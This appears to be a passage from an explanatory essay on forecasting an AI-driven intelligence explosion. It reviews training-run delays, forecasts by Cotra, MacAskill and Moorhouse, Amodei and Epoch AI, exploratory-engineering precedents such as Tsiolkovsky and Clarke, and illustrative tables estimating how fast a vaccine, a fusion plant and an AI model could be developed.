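The calculation leaves out limits on computing and data, and the time it takes to train a model. The ninth doubling takes only about 15 days, but the largest training runs can currently take three months or more. If the calculation is continued, its result becomes infinite less than two months later.

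Suppose every improvement takes three months to reach the AI systems that do the research, because somebody has to train a new model first, and the rest of the equation stays the same. Without the delay, software becomes about 370 times as good in 17 months, and progress is then ten times as fast as at the start. With the delay, reaching that level takes about 33 months, and progress is then only about 2.6 times as fast as at the start. If software had kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would have taken 38 months. A three-month delay would therefore cancel most of the early acceleration, although growth would continue to speed up afterwards.

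This example is deliberately harsh, because many improvements don't require a new model. Developers can improve an existing model by giving it better tools or further training, which takes much less time than training a new one. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Forethought expects such improvements to shorten both training runs and experiments as the explosion proceeds.

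If developers could halve the length of a run every time they doubled its efficiency, the delay would shrink as 1/*A*, and the model could again reach infinity in finite time. But a company that uses more efficient training to finish in six weeks instead of twelve can't also use that gain to train a more capable model in twelve. The updates in a run also have to happen in order, so its length probably can't fall indefinitely. Ord expects it to reach some minimum, which would end the most explosive phase early.

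Nobody outside the leading companies knows how quickly generation times are falling. Ord suggests requiring these companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by reward. Chan and colleagues want standard reports to governments and auditors on how much training runs and experiments are slowing progress.

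## Estimating when particular technologies would arrive once AI does the research

Models of an intelligence explosion give dates for AI, but not for technologies such as vaccines or power stations. To predict when those would arrive, a forecaster also has to estimate how long each would take to develop with AI doing the research, which very few people have tried to do.

### What the AI Futures Project forecasts

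On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would rather use alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

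Their main evidence was a METR report from five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

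Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the length of the tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project had predicted in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

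Both milestones in the November forecast concern work that people do at a computer, so even if the forecast is exactly right, AI could reach them before anyone had changed a reactor, factory or clinical trial. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the date when AI takes over AI research from whether progress then accelerates. The date of the first fusion power station depends on both, and on how long people or robots take to test and build it.

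### Cotra's year or two

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology far faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she thinks, they will probably have things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. She is counting from when those agents exist, so her forecast would point to 2028 or 2029 only if they arrived in 2027.

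Cotra has said the most about the human decisions involved. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she doubted regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies face little regulation and already want to automate everything they do. Her argument is reasonable for chip designers but doesn't apply to hospitals.

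Cotra's assumptions about experiments and construction became clear in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee about "self-sufficient AI", which could keep running and multiplying if every human died (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Such an AI would need its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance of it existing within twenty years at less than 10%.

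Lee expects the step from a humanoid robot that works as well as a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair to take 10 to 20 years. One of his examples is a small delivery robot that worked well on a university campus six years ago but still isn't common. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades, because so much of the know-how was in people's heads.

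Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that know-how, because automating chip production is so profitable, and that AI that learns quickly could recover the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might not need a billion robots, because it could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop microscopic machines that copy themselves. The two disagree about how fast minds far more intelligent than ours could discover radically new technology, and neither has data that could settle it.

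Cotra's more recent statements are just as bold but less specific. In November, Mother Jones quoted her as expecting the AI systems that emerge from the feedback loop to develop novel weapons "very quickly". She also told 80,000 Hours there's a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast more broadly that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after it matches human researchers. They measure progress by productivity, which grows by 1.25% a year in their model, so a century of progress multiplies it by about 3.5.

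One estimate first treats research as pure thinking. Because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work, making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. The estimate's conservative scenario for AI gives ten million times as much, enough for about 300 years of progress.

Then they allow for experiments and equipment by assuming that

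research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

and that the speed of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75. With no extra equipment, making technology advance ten times as fast at first takes 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)), or about 80 times as much thinking. If thinking were the only input, 22 times as much would do. Since they expect AI to supply vastly more than 80 times as much, equipment hardly changes their conclusion.

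But in this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the two instead combine like Jones's harmonic mean, with the same weights, unlimited thinking raises research effort by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Progress then speeds up by a factor of only 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5, until somebody adds equipment. The forecast therefore depends much more on how well thinking can replace experiments than on whether AI research effort grows a millionfold or a billionfold.

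MacAskill and Moorhouse test a similar worry in a footnote, following a suggestion by Phil Trammell. If the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because the remaining tasks have to be done in order, then multiplying the number of researchers by ten million makes progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that their case is then no longer clear, especially once they also account for ideas getting harder to find.

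They give several reasons to expect weaker physical limits than this. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments, reuse old data, and replace some tests with simulations. People could move into laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could later take over. They expect human decisions to speed up much less. In 2020, for example, American regulators held their advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

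MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a fixed lag of a few years before the extra research leads to new technology, which would delay the fast decade but not prevent it. However, their forecast is an average over all technologies, so it is little help in estimating when a particular drug will arrive. They point out that a century of progress could happen with none in medicine, if fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

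### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also counts those 5 to 10 years from when the AI arrives.

Amodei thought that five things would limit what intelligence could do:

- The outside world has its own speed, because cells divide and machines run at a certain rate.
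- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very good mind can't predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

He expected these limits to be strict at first. Over time AI would find ways around many of them, for example by inventing faster experiments, although it could never get around physical laws.

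Amodei therefore agrees with Kelly that thinking isn't enough, but disagrees about how long the remaining work will take once AI has done the thinking. He assumes that AI will run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by directing people, as a professor directs students. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect the benefit. The benefit of a very effective drug could be detected sooner, though that would do less to speed up trials that must detect rare side effects or that study a disease that takes years to progress.

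AI could not make a single project like Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine ten times as fast, because fixed waits took up about 38% of the time. Biology as a whole could still advance ten times as fast if AI ran many more projects at once, or if most of them didn't need long trials.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. That would delay the start of the 5 to 10 years, but it wouldn't change how much biological progress would occur in that period.

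### Epoch AI's proposal

Epoch AI thinks forecasters have studied how good AI might become much more carefully than how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests working on one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
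3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The forecast for Cotra's near-light-speed spacecraft depends on how large a craft the definition requires. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram of a craft has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. A one-gram probe would need about as much energy as a large nuclear power station generates in a day. A 1,000-tonne ship would need roughly 200 times as much as the whole world uses in a year, even with a perfect engine. The AI agents might conceivably launch the probe within two years, but they would have to build an energy industry far bigger than today's before they could launch the ship.

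Epoch AI doubts that broad economic measures can replace estimates of when particular technologies would arrive. World output could grow a hundredfold without showing whether anyone could upload a brain or build a nanomachine.

In response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests that forecasters start with an easier case, such as a billion AI systems that are only as good as top human experts. If those systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least know which steps had held them up, and could then debate whether greater intelligence would help.

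This reasoning can prove that a technology would come quickly, but not that it would come slowly, because a smarter system might find a faster route that the forecaster missed. In the 1990s, anyone estimating the time needed to work out 200 million protein structures would have multiplied the time per experiment by 200 million, but AlphaFold later predicted about that many without a new experiment for each one.

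### Exploratory engineering

The proposal builds on *exploratory engineering*, an older practice that the American engineer Eric Drexler named. An exploratory engineer designs something that nobody can build yet and checks the design against known physics.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, did this for space rockets in 1903. For a rocket in empty space, he showed that

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

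Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket's starting mass has to be e^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times its final mass. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, so the starting mass would have to be more than 70,000 times the final mass. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder wouldn't, 41 years before any rocket reached space.

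In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites above the equator. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it stays above the same point on the ground. The first such satellite went up 19 years later.

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they support its case. Other examples are less favorable. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published designs for space colonies, checked the physics, and gave 1988 as the earliest date for a colony of 10,000 people, but no such colony has been built. Drexler published a detailed analysis of molecular nanotechnology in 1992, and nobody has built the machines he described. Neither case shows that the design was impossible. The success rate of such designs is unknown because nobody has compiled a full list of them.

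The successful designs didn't come with reliable dates either. Tsiolkovsky's equation doesn't account for how much governments spend on rockets. The first rocket to reach space was a German weapon that burned alcohol, and hydrogen rockets didn't fly until the 1960s. Clarke pictured crewed stations, which would have been much harder to launch than the small automatic satellites that transistors made possible. In both cases the physics was right, but engineers took a different route from the one proposed. Epoch AI accepts this limit, and says the method is better at finding a plausible route to a technology than at predicting when it will arrive.

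### Binder's solar power system

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asked how fast a solar power system could produce enough energy to build a copy of itself if robots did all the work.

Binder's panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. Each square metre takes about 4.1 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night. It therefore repays its energy in

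4,100,000 / 40 ≈ 100,000 seconds

or a little more than a day. Today's silicon panels take about a year, largely because they contain enough glass and metal to last for decades. Binder designs his to last one year, since a system that doubles every few weeks doesn't need old panels.

Batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time to about 10 days. After also counting the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double in 16 days at best. With transport delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time is a month at most for any of his designs.

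*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no new breakthroughs. But today's economy has too few of the machines that make other machines, so energy production couldn't double in the first two years after full automation, and would take about four. These limits apply only to energy. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could well be slower, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. He also gives a more conservative estimate, based on statistics for American industry.

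The gap between 16 days and four years comes mostly from different assumptions about what exists at the start. The 16-day figure requires mature versions of several technologies, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. His solar cells aren't yet widely used. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours. AI might supply these advances quickly, but someone would still have to test whether the panels and batteries survive a year outdoors. Unless a faster test gave reliable results, that would take more than twenty times as long as the 16-day doubling.

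### A vaccine, a fusion plant and an AI model

A rough version of Epoch AI's method also works for more familiar technologies. Suppose AI thinks 100 times as fast as today's researchers and controls capable robots, and each project's steps happen one after another. The times and speed-ups below are illustrative, though the starting times for the vaccine and the fusion plant are based on the long schedules typical of their fields.

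| Part of the project | New vaccine | First fusion power station | New AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 years ÷ 100 = 11 days | 6 years ÷ 100 = 22 days | 4 months ÷ 100 = 1 day |
| Testing | 5 years ÷ 2 = 2.5 years | 7 years ÷ 2 = 3.5 years | 4 months ÷ 2 = 2 months |
| Building | 1 year ÷ 4 = 3 months | 10 years ÷ 4 = 2.5 years | 3 months ÷ 1.5 = 2 months |
| Approval | 1 year ÷ 2 = 6 months | 2 years ÷ 2 = 1 year | 1 month ÷ 2 = 2 weeks |
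| **Total** | **10 years → 3.3 years** | **25 years → 7.1 years** | **12 months → 4.5 months** |

Testing goes twice as fast because AI chooses better experiments and needs fewer, although each one takes as long as before. For the AI model, testing means running small experiments on chips, and building means the main training run, in which updates have to happen one after another. Robots build the fusion plant and the vaccine factory.

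*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats researchers' work and computing for experiments as about equally important, so thinking and testing start out equal in the AI model. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may already be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, but that the company's AI is improving only about twice as fast.

The three projects speed up by similar factors, between 2.6 and 3.5, so the slowest project remains the slowest. A company could develop 18 AI models, one after another, before the fusion plant opened.

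Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed assumption | Vaccine | Fusion plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 7.1 years | 4.5 months |
| Thinking goes a million times as fast | 3.3 years | 7.0 years | 4.5 months |
| Testing goes no faster than today | 5.8 years | 10.6 years | 6.5 months |
| Building goes no faster than today | 4.0 years | 14.6 years | 5.5 months |
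| Approval goes no faster than today | 3.8 years | 8.1 years | 5.0 months |
| The first attempt fails, and everything before approval happens twice | 6.1 years | 13.1 years | 8.6 months |

Beyond a certain point, the speed at which AI thinks hardly affects these estimates. If it thought 10 times as fast as people instead of 100 times, the vaccine would take only three months longer. The estimate for the fusion plant depends most on the assumption that robots can build it four times as fast as people can, and the estimates for the vaccine and the AI model depend most on the assumption that the first attempt works.

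Much greater intelligence could invalidate that last assumption. A project that would have needed four attempts might succeed on the first, and AI would then save far more time than the table shows. Forecasters would therefore need to measure how well AI can predict results in each field.

The disease a vaccine targets matters more than any of these assumptions. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days without superhuman AI, while researchers have been trying to develop an HIV vaccine since the 1980s. A forecast for "a new vaccine" could therefore be wrong by decades even if it estimated every speed-up correctly.
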